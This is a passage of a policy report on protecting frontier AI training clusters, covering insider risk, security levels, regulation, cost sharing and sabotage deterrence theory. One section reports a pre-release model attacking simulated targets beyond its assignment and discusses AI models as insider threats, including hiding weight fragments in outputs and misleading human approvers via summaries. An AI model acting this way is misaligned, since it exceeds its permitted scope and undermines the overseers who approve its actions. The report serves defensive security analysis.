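If each of 50 employees has a 1 percent chance of being recruited as a spy, the chance of at least one recruit is 39 percent and the chance of at least two is 9 percent. With ten employees, the figures fall to about 10 percent and 0.4 percent. Two-person control therefore helps most when very few people have access. These figures assume that each recruitment is independent, which may not be true, because a spy who has already joined can recommend a friend for a job.

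The same two-person rule applies to the rooms, which only employees at the highest sensitivity level may enter without an escort. These restrictions would be hard to follow in a large cluster with hourly repairs. A site with 1,000 technicians would have to vet all of them to the highest level or find them escorts.

### How other proposals compare

| Document | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
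| SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) | Buildings, networks, chips, staff and suppliers | Only measures that take years to prepare |
| NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson) | Computers, storage, networks and management systems | Few specific requirements |
| Gap analysis (Foundation for American Innovation) | Existing standards, applied to training clusters with one owner | Finds gaps but mostly leaves the new controls to others |
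| Secure inference design (RAND) | Running finished models | No training, and little contact with the outside |

The NIST draft, published in July 2026, is the least demanding. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging users' requests, checking every user and device continuously, and requiring human approval before a model goes into service. They mention rate-limited gateways as an option for some high-security sites, but give no figures. They leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the staff and the supply chain to other work. The draft is a foundation for later guidelines and it would be unfair to judge it as a finished standard, but developers could not use it to show that they are safe from a foreign intelligence service.

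The Foundation for American Innovation examined widely used security standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which companies most often cite to reassure customers. It found that these standards are sound for ordinary data centers but were not designed for training clusters. For example, they don't treat checkpoints as critical assets, and they assume inspection points that a cluster's internal network lacks. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's existing catalog of security controls rather than starting over. Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 draft this way.

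RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running finished models. It would divide the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction. Critical components would be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that they behave as intended. RAND believes developers could build such a facility today with proven technology. In 2024, it had called protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers "currently not feasible", and some of the necessary measures might have taken five years, according to SecurityWeek.

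These judgments are compatible because the new design sacrifices most of the features that make internet-connected models hard to protect. Its software is fixed, few people can enter, and it has little contact with outside systems. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would suit a military that wants to run one model for a year, but not a company that changes its models every few weeks. Even with the diodes, the design still needs an output limit, because answers have to leave and an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in them.

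### What developers claim and who has checked

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put its ASL-3 security standard into effect for Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and an early version of output limits. The standard aimed to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, so it was closest to RAND's SL3, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. About a week before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders. It has since rewritten the policy.

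Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models with some dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that can automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models, and outsiders cannot tell from them what level Google has reached. OpenAI's framework commits the company to stronger security as its models become more dangerous but does not use RAND's levels. The three companies are therefore difficult to compare, even using their own descriptions of their security.

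Outside auditors have examined several large developers under SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Those audits are useful evidence that a company manages passwords, updates and access properly, but they provide little evidence about whether a state could copy a checkpoint across the cluster's internal network. No outside assessment of a frontier developer against RAND's security levels appears to be public. A company has good reasons to keep the details of such an assessment secret, but it could publish the assessor's name, the level tested and the result.

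The SL5 draft would not solve this problem by itself. It lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, a job that a government agency does for rooms holding classified intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues list self-certification among their open questions. It seems much too weak for SL5, because the security chief works for executives who want to release models quickly.

### AI models as attackers and as insiders

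RAND defined its levels by the number of experts an attacker has, and AI models can increasingly replace those experts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own was growing faster than the trend since 2024. If a model could do the work of 90 of the 100 specialists in an SL4 operation, a criminal group with ten people could attempt one. The group would still lack a state's spies, legal protection and access to telephone networks, so AI should help attackers most with hacking and least with planting employees or tampering with hardware. An output limit remains useful in either case, because a more skilled attacker still can't send more data through it.

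Defenders also have less time to react. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between when a software flaw is published and the first attack that uses it has fallen sharply since 2018. Developers can use AI to find and fix flaws too, and they have early access to their own best models. But they may have to test each repair on a cluster in the middle of a training run, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

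The models themselves may also become insider threats. In September 2026 the UK institute reported that a pre-release OpenAI model, tested without its usual cyber safeguards, sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment. A developer that gives such a model access to its code and clusters has an insider that works much faster than a person and can't be vetted with a background check. Even a harmless coding assistant can reveal secrets if it has read the whole codebase and answers questions from employees who should see only part of it.

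Isolated enclaves, signed programs and output limits should help against a misbehaving model as much as against a human spy. Thiergart and colleagues say defenses against the two overlap substantially, though their draft has no measures specifically for misbehaving models. Two-person control would need some changes, because if a model both prepares a request and summarizes it for the two approvers, they may both approve something they don't understand.

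### The cost in speed, openness and hiring

SL1 and SL2 add little burden because they are mostly ordinary good practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable at SL3 and to change how the whole company works at SL4 and SL5. A researcher who now tries five ideas in a day might manage one if each needed a review and a signature. A free software library, which takes seconds to download on an ordinary computer, would have to be brought in through a screening area. At SL5, staff could not skip the rules even to repair a system that had stopped working.

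Secrecy also makes research worse. The main way to protect methods is compartmentalization, where each team learns only what it needs. At SL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, so compartmentalization could lead a company to develop fewer new methods. Tighter review of publications would also leave outside scientists with less information for checking a developer's safety claims.

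Staffing rules may be the hardest security measures to accept. At SL4, employees would have to report some personal relationships and accept strict limits on foreign travel and on where they work. At SL5, some might have to live on site. American security clearances normally require citizenship, yet more than a third of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, according to a study of 2022 data by the think tank MacroPolo. A company that excluded these researchers would lose much of its talent, possibly to the rivals it was trying to guard against. The SL5 draft does not yet explain how to vet foreign citizens to the same standard.

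The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption of strict security. They did not really dispute that such security is expensive or that states are a serious threat. For most of a developer's work, SL3 looks like a sensible target because it addresses the insiders and criminals that every developer faces. The strictest rules make more sense for a small group working with one or two unreleased models. A developer that might want such a group by 2029 should start on the shielded building and the chip requirements now, because both take a long time and it can cancel either one later.

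## Dividing the work and the cost between governments and companies

The company that owns a training cluster has little reason to pay for all of its shielded buildings, vetted staff and air defenses, because much of the loss would fall on the rest of the country if a foreign state stole a model or destroyed the site. Governments have a reason to cover the remaining cost, but they don't own or run the clusters and know less than the companies about how they work.

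### Why companies spend too little

Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality. IAPS applies the idea to AI data centers: a breach can harm national security and the victim's competitors, and the victim pays for neither. A simple model gives the size of the resulting gap. Suppose that every h dollars of yearly spending halves the chance of a theft. A company that counts only its own loss and a government that counts everyone's will then want budgets that differ by:

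spending gap = h × log₂(total loss ÷ company's own loss)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of theft is 20 percent a year without protection and that each halving of that chance costs $100 million a year. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and the whole country, including the company, $40 billion. The company does best for itself by spending about $280 million a year, which leaves a 2.9 percent chance of theft. The best amount for the country is about $580 million a year, which leaves a 0.4 percent chance. In this example, a company that considers only its own losses still pays for most of the reduction in risk, and the case for public money applies only to the remaining $300 million or so a year.

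The real gap is probably wider, because later defenses cost more. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that each added layer is much more expensive than the one before, while its benefits spread across society. They argue for more government partnerships, standards and audits. Three of them disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such audits.

Competition further weakens companies' incentive to spend on testing and security. A company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Customers also can't see how well a company guards its model, so they won't pay extra for better security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay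 the full price of a good one. An audit that is hard to fake helps by showing customers which companies guard their models well.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which competition among the firms that build on an AI model generally leads its provider to invest more in safety, because unsafe models cost those firms money. These customers probably put less pressure on the provider to prevent theft, because they suffer when a model misbehaves but may never notice that someone has copied it.

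Companies' incentives to prevent harm also differ by threat. The owner of a bombed data center loses its buildings and chips, worth $35 billion at a site like New Carlisle, so it has good reason to protect them. A developer whose weights are stolen still has the model, so it has less reason to prevent the theft, and a dealer who sells chips to a smuggler profits from the sale.

### Why governments cannot simply take over

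In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized him to seize them. Congress could authorize seizing a data center, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, and the government would need engineers who could keep the cluster working. The government has less experience with frontier AI than it had with nuclear weapons. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that private firms, rather than the military, have driven frontier AI.

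Government ownership would not guarantee security either. IAPS notes that foreign states frequently breach even high-security government systems. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, the same kind of records a vetting program for AI staff would create.

However, only a government can do some of the work, such as tapping a foreign spy agency's communications, granting security clearances or lending out its own hackers to test defenses. Gekker and colleagues think developers could reach SL3 on RAND's scale in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to require active help from national security agencies. That is later than the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

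### Who does what at a one-gigawatt cluster

The table divides the work for an American site about the size of New Carlisle. The three columns after the threat column describe the current situation, and the last column gives a suggested test.

| Threat | Who can detect it | Who has legal power to act | Who pays | What would prove the work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off supply | Chipmakers, server makers and the owner | Congress and the Commerce Department, through subsidies and trade rules | Owner for spare parts; chipmakers and taxpayers for factories | A count of the spares and a factory trial without Taiwan's help |
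| Diverted chips | Owner, from its inventory; chipmaker, if the chips check in | BIS and federal prosecutors | Owner and chipmaker; taxpayers for BIS | Randomly chosen chips sign a new number in front of an inspector |
| Drone attack | Owner's sensors; military radar | Trained police and federal officers; the armed forces in a war | Owner for walls, sensors and spares; taxpayers for air defense | A drill with a test drone and a timed switch to backup power |
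| Foreign intrusion | Developer and owner, on their networks; the National Security Agency (NSA) and FBI, from intelligence | Developer and owner can disconnect systems; the FBI can investigate and arrest | Developer and owner; taxpayers for intelligence | A government team tries to steal a dummy model and fails |
| Insider | Employer, from access logs; the FBI, from foreign contacts | Employer can withdraw access; the FBI can investigate and arrest | Employer; taxpayers for any clearances | An employee secretly asked to copy dummy weights gets caught |

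A site's owner has no legal power to shoot down a drone. Spies pose a different problem, because the government and the company each have only part of the information needed to catch them. The FBI may know that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a certain engineer, while only his employer knows that he has started logging in at 3 a.m.

Holding the "owner" responsible is also difficult because several companies can be involved in one cluster. At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, while other companies supply equipment and repairs. IAPS lists weaknesses as among the most urgent to fix when their defense is split between several vendors. A contract between the developer and the owner could name which of them is responsible for defending against each threat, and would cost almost nothing.

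### Sharing intelligence and vetting staff

Banks, hospitals and power companies already have organizations for exchanging warnings about attacks with each other and with the government. Gekker and colleagues propose one for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, does some of this for a few leading developers, but shares little detail about security. Companies worry that sharing could expose them to lawsuits or antitrust complaints. A 2015 law protected them from liability for sharing signs of a cyberattack, but American Security Project reports that Congress let it lapse in September 2025 and renewed it only through September 30, 2026. Companies are unlikely to build a lasting system if this protection could expire every year.

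No federal rule requires background checks for people who work in AI data centers, according to the American Security Project, although cloud services for federal agencies must meet separate security requirements. Gekker and colleagues write that the government could extend security clearances to AI staff in sensitive jobs, or run only part of the process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The partial check looks better for most technicians and for the many researchers who are not American citizens.

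Waiting months for the result of each investigation, and losing good people who fail or refuse, would hurt more than the expense. If a thorough investigation costs $6,000, checking 1,000 technicians costs $6 million, about the cost of leaving New Carlisle idle for eight hours. An agency that warns a company about an applicant must also decide what it can say without exposing its source, and the applicant needs some way to contest a mistake.

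### What binds companies now

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan that describes how they protect unreleased model weights. But developers choose their own measures, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what 76 minutes of idleness would cost at New Carlisle. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably go unreported.

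New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a similar plan and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, but Congress had not enacted the proposal by July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). It looks less likely to pass after the November elections. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), which predicts that states will move faster than Congress on AI.

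The broadest duty is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. This applies to models sold in the EU even if the cluster is elsewhere. An accompanying voluntary code of practice asks developers to report a theft of model weights within five days, even if it harms no one. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these developers, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and it sent out requests for information that month. A company's answers can reveal a missing policy, but they can't show whether its defenses work. The word "adequate" is also vague enough that its meaning could be disputed for years.

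American federal law mostly covers specific dealings with foreigners. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists reviews of foreign investment and nearby real estate purchases, a Justice Department program on sensitive data, and export controls. None of these sets a general standard for how well a developer must guard its model weights.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not set one either. President Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee it all. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that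 it names no common auditor or testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the auditing provision a giant loophole. Her firm sells such assessments, but the objection is a good one, since a company that picks its own auditor and test can hardly fail.

The accord has two larger gaps when it comes to protecting clusters. Its controls concern what a model might do, such as hacking or helping to make chemical weapons, and don't mention theft of the weights or attacks on the building. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also did not sign it, although they own the chips at three of the five largest American sites.

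### Comparing six routes

Governments could go further in several ways, and could combine them.

| Route | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Companies' own staff and auditors | Companies choose easy targets and friendly auditors |
| Conditions in government contracts | Higher contract prices | Companies refuse the work or protect only the government's share |
| Critical-infrastructure status | Agency staff and incident reports | More paperwork and little extra protection |
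| Mandatory rules with audits | Compliance and slower research | Auditors check documents instead of defenses |
| Secure sites on federal land | Guards, shielding and connections | Tenants get fast power but ordinary security |
| Government-run facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | Chips age and the best engineers stay elsewhere |

Contracts are the quickest way for governments to make companies' security promises binding. Under S. 5601, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, the Pentagon's largest AI contractors would have to report how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights. They would also have to recertify this information every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill covers companies that have at least $100 million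 in Pentagon AI contracts and either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use models from a company that did.

It requires reports rather than any particular level of security, and it lapses in January if Congress does not pass it. The Pentagon's buying power is also limited. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers, less than 1 percent of the cost of New Carlisle. Anthropic has already risked losing the Pentagon's business over terms it disliked.

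Contract conditions also require a way to measure whether companies meet them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a blueprint for federal AI rules on these grounds, arguing that the blueprint's audits and purchasing conditions depend on steps it doesn't state. An official who wants to buy only from companies at SL4 first needs an agreed test for SL4.

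The US government recognizes 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water, and gives each a lead agency. AI data centers have no sector of their own. The American Security Project wants to make them the seventeenth, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so that one agency would study the risks and lead the response to an attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would also include developers and AI hardware. Its proposal would make federal help available, but choosing a lead agency could be difficult because Commerce and Treasury already have large roles in AI policy, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

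The case for designation gets stronger as other sectors come to depend on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. CISA is preparing a rule that would require companies in the 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* says the rule could cover more than 300,000 organizations, though its boundaries are unclear. Designation would make it easier to write reporting rules specifically for data centers.

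However, the hacked water utilities in Littleton and Aliquippa belonged to a sector designated as critical infrastructure. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity, but it withdrew the instruction within months after several states and industry groups sued. Designation makes an agency responsible for a sector, but the agency also needs staff and clear legal powers to do the job. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supports designating AI but warns of a "compliance ceiling", where companies do only what the checklist asks.

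Mandatory rules with audits would reach companies that ignore the other routes, but they would almost certainly need an act of Congress. President Trump's executive order of June 2 invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, but states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The White House had postponed an almost identical draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks lobbied against it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee vote in August, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

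*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* compares two basic ways to increase companies' investment in AI safety. Audits and fines do so without public money, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but taxpayers pay for them. Companies can also claim security subsidies for defenses they would have bought anyway.

Based on the spending model above, the law could require every large cluster to meet something close to SL3 at the company's expense, since most of that protection is in the company's own interest. An auditor not chosen by the company would check compliance. The government would pay only for stronger protection at the few sites whose models foreign governments would most like to steal, and only after a government team had tried and failed to break in. Officials would still have to decide which sites qualify, and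 companies would lobby hard over the list.

### Federal sites, national laboratories and what has money

The Energy Department's national laboratories are the obvious place to try stronger protection. They have guarded nuclear secrets for decades, and Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers. A 2025 law gave the department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on AI models for science. That is less than half a percent of the cost of New Carlisle, and the money is for research rather than protecting commercial weights.

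CSIS warns that such partnerships would move data among laboratories, companies and universities with uneven security, so an intruder could steal it from the weakest partner. It also warns that a spy who only wanted a company's model could appear to be probing nuclear systems, which might provoke a much harsher response than the spy expected.

The larger plans are further from completion. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers that private developers would build and finance. The sites' main attractions are land and power. An order by President Biden would have required tenants on federal land to meet security standards, but President Trump revoked it that same month. His AI Action Plan called for new standards for high-security military and intelligence data centers. The American Security Project reported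 that nobody had produced them as of June 2026.

Government-run clusters cost the most. In November 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a program for advanced AI modeled on the Manhattan Project. The administration has since asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That would pay for the New Carlisle cluster and about a third of another like it. The money is still only a request, in a separate package that Republicans hoped to pass by a simple majority. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", and the Republican majorities end in January.

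Even if funded, a government cluster would need new chips every few years to stay near the frontier. It would suit classified work that needs full isolation, and it could show whether SL5 is practical. But it would not secure the commercial clusters where companies train the best models.

### Would security rules protect large companies or hide their mistakes?

Strict rules cost small developers a larger share of their budgets. If a given level of security costs $300 million a year regardless of a company's size, that is 3 percent of a $10 billion budget but 30 percent of a $1 billion one. Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies, as California does and S. 5601 would, but this leaves a small developer with an excellent model an easy target. Letting such companies rent space in a shared secure facility would protect them better. Some leaders of large companies fought hard against the mild draft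 order in May, which casts doubt on the idea that these companies want rules in order to keep out competitors.

A related fear is that officials will use security powers to punish companies they dislike. The June order lets the government help choose which "trusted partners" get early access to powerful models but gives no criteria for the choice, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said this could "open the door to potential weaponization", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the fear reasonable. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, though companies will always find it hard to challenge an agency that relies on classified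 evidence.

The harder objection is that a company could keep an embarrassing safety test secret by calling it a security matter, and a government partner might willingly help. But companies already keep much from the public. The American Security Project says that operators rarely report physical intrusions to the authorities or the public, because no rule requires it. If companies had to report incidents confidentially, at least one agency would know what had happened, and it could publish yearly totals. Congress could also require in any security law that the results of safety tests stay public unless the details would help someone steal or misuse a model.

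## Whether protecting compute deters attack or invites it

Guards, shielding and concrete make a cluster harder to rob or destroy. But a rival may also take them as a sign that the cluster's owner is building something dangerous, and decide to attack before the defenses are complete. Strategists disagree about whether governments should harden their clusters, threaten to punish attackers, or deliberately leave the clusters exposed.

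### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known case for leaving compute exposed comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that alone possessed it might quickly invent weapons that overwhelmed everyone else's, perhaps even nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before that happened, and because every government can foresee this, none should bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

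A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state threatens to strike before a rival's project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains this difference in timing.

MAIM depends on three practical premises. First, rivals must be able to see how far a project has got, which Hendrycks and Khoja think is easy for a capable state because security at most AI companies is lax. Second, clusters must be vulnerable, and they point out that the largest are too big and hot to put underground easily. Third, attackers must be able to control escalation, so the theory includes a ladder of steps that each give the rival a chance to stop: covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

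To keep this balance stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to say which projects they would find intolerable, accept inspections, and build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also advise against hardening the clusters, which conflicts with most of the advice above on shelters, dispersal and SL5 security.

### The attacker's calculation

Let L be the loss a state expects from a rival's lead, p the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the cost of the retaliation that follows. The state attacks if:

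L × p > C

The units are arbitrary, and so are the numbers in the table.

| Situation | L | p | L × p | C | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed cluster | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 30 | Yes |
| Hardened cluster | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | No |
| Hardened cluster, greater fear | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Exposed cluster, harsher retaliation | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 80 | No |

Hardening deters attack on these numbers, unless the rival becomes so frightened that it would attack even with a poor chance of success. But the table covers only a single moment of decision, and in practice the attacker can choose when to strike.

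Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the project will produce a decisive lead, which would cost it 100. It can attack now, or wait until it knows and attack only if the threat is real:

attack now = 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 6

wait = 0.6 × (0.6 × 100 − 30) = 18

Waiting is better because 40 percent of the time the attacker avoids a pointless war. Suppose the cluster's owner starts building defenses that will cut an attack's chance of success to 20 percent. A later attack would be worth 20 and cost 30, so the attacker would never launch it. Waiting is then worth nothing, while attacking now is still worth 6, so the owner's decision to build defenses gives a rival who would have waited a reason to attack immediately.

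The result depends on how alarmed the rival already is. If it puts the chance of a decisive lead at 30 percent, an immediate attack is worth −12, so it does not attack the construction site. Small improvements are also fairly safe. In the first example, the owner can cut the attacker's chance of success to just above 40 percent without making an immediate attack the better choice. A government that wants hardened clusters should therefore build them early, while few people expect a decisive lead.

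*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a related formula for a nuclear first strike, in which the enemy retaliates only if the strike fails:

smallest gain worth a strike = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the fixed cost of acting. If I is 10 and D is 100, the attacker must stand to gain about 22 when π is 90 percent, 120 when it is 50 percent and 1,000 when it is 10 percent. In the same model, a country that holds back from a race to build human-level AI doesn't make a global catastrophe less likely, because its rival may cause one anyway, so the size of the catastrophe restrains neither country. The threat of sabotage might, because a country could avoid being sabotaged by leaving the race.

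### Can rivals see the threshold, and can they stop the project?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argue that everyone recognizes a nuclear launch, but AI improves in small steps, so a country could approach superintelligence without ever taking one step that justifies a war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence research, tests deterrence by sabotage against seven conditions and calls the lack of clear red lines its main problem. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can improve considerably after training ends, yet a foreign government has to judge all this from outside.

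Hendrycks proposes one red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. MIRI objects that this is about the last moment when anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the process takes months or years in most projections, and that deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. The comparison is limited because a power outage is obvious to both governments, whereas they could argue for months about how much of a laboratory's research its models were doing.

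Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that under MAIM a state is supposed to win them by threatening sabotage, and it can't make a precise threat until it has them. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, which MIRI considers unprecedented. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes a similar complaint about visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defense against the charge that MAIM causes the danger, but it doesn't make MAIM more workable for a president who has to decide whether the intelligence is good enough to justify an attack.

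MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project rather than stop it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI developers can restart from a checkpoint, and an attacker would struggle to reach chips of several types in many buildings under different operators. In the war games in MIRI's essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add that spreading training over many sites, or hiding it underground, would leave fewer worthwhile targets.

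Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can still be useful if a determined rival carries on. They argue that early sabotage would warn the rival off the riskiest methods, and that the money it spent on hardening would not go into research. This is plausible, but much weaker than the original claim. Slowing a project by a few months may be worthwhile if the steps are covert and cheap, but it would be very hard to justify missile strikes for that delay.

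Hardening also changes which attacks remain open to a rival. Suppose a developer makes its cluster nearly immune to spies and hackers but leaves the building exposed to missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) views deterrence more favorably than racing, since deterrence would slow both sides down, but warns that in such a case only the threat of missiles would remain. A missile strike is the attack most likely to start a war, which makes this the best argument against hardening. Yet it would be strange to leave model weights unguarded against criminals and every other foreign government to preserve one rival's options short of a missile strike.

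### Stolen weights and mistaken attacks

Theft also complicates the theory. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The American lead would then not be decisive, and China would have less reason to attack. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their essay that stealing the weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. If so, strong protection against theft removes a rival's least violent way to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models.

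A state may also attack by mistake or misjudge the response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even cyber sabotage could be extremely risky for China. Hendrycks and Khoja blame such risks on the race itself and say that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce them. These measures might help if the two governments set them up before they are needed.

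The whole argument also requires leaders to believe in superintelligence strongly enough to risk war over it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the case into premises and gives the first a probability of about 70 percent, because it expects China to become much more aware of what AI could do. If an argument had four independent premises, each 70 percent likely, the chance that all four hold would be 24 percent. IAPS also expects that a country could still retaliate after an AI-enabled first strike on its nuclear forces, because it can disconnect its command systems from outside networks and would probably have dozens of usable warheads left. A government that trusted its nuclear forces this much would have less reason to fear a rival's lead in AI.

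### Promising to punish theft and sabotage

A government could instead treat its clusters as off limits to everyone. Gekker and colleagues list a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage among the ten most important priorities in AI security, and say that no American office is currently responsible for writing one. They propose a detailed, mostly classified policy for officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement for adversaries. The policy would match acts such as stealing weights, sabotaging a cluster or coercing an AI company's staff to different levels of response, including sanctions and diplomatic penalties.

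According to Gekker and colleagues, the US government can usually identify who was behind a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it in public. The strategy would therefore have to specify in advance how Washington will respond when the accused government denies responsibility. They also warn that an official list of strategic AI assets would show adversaries which assets are valuable and perhaps which are vulnerable.

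This policy raises C in the formula. It looks well suited to deterring ordinary theft and sabotage, where the attacker wants an advantage but can live without it. It should work badly on a government that fears for its survival, which may accept almost any punishment. Threats to punish spying have a further weakness, because the United States spies on its rivals too and will not stop.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version, in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its projects and hides their progress. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. Of the three measures, secrecy looks like the mistaken one, because a rival that can't see inside the projects has to guess L, and frightened officials tend to overestimate it.

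A government can also try to lower L on both sides. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can survive the transition whoever is ahead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurances as well as resilience. A country has little reason to start a war over the lead if it expects to survive coming second. These plans cost more than a threat, and nobody can be sure that defenses will work against weapons that don't exist yet, but the plans depend less on judging a rival's thinking correctly.

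### What the 2026 strikes tested

The attacks on data centers in the Gulf and Russia settle one premise, that clusters are vulnerable.

These strikes provide little evidence about the rest of MAIM. Iran and Ukraine were already at war, so one more strike added little to the retaliation they faced, and C was close to zero. C would be far larger for a state at peace. There is also no good evidence that either country struck to prevent a decisive AI lead. Iran hit commercial cloud sites, and Ukraine was retaliating for attacks on its own data centers. Yandex's supercomputers trained AI models but were much too small to pose a threat of superintelligence.

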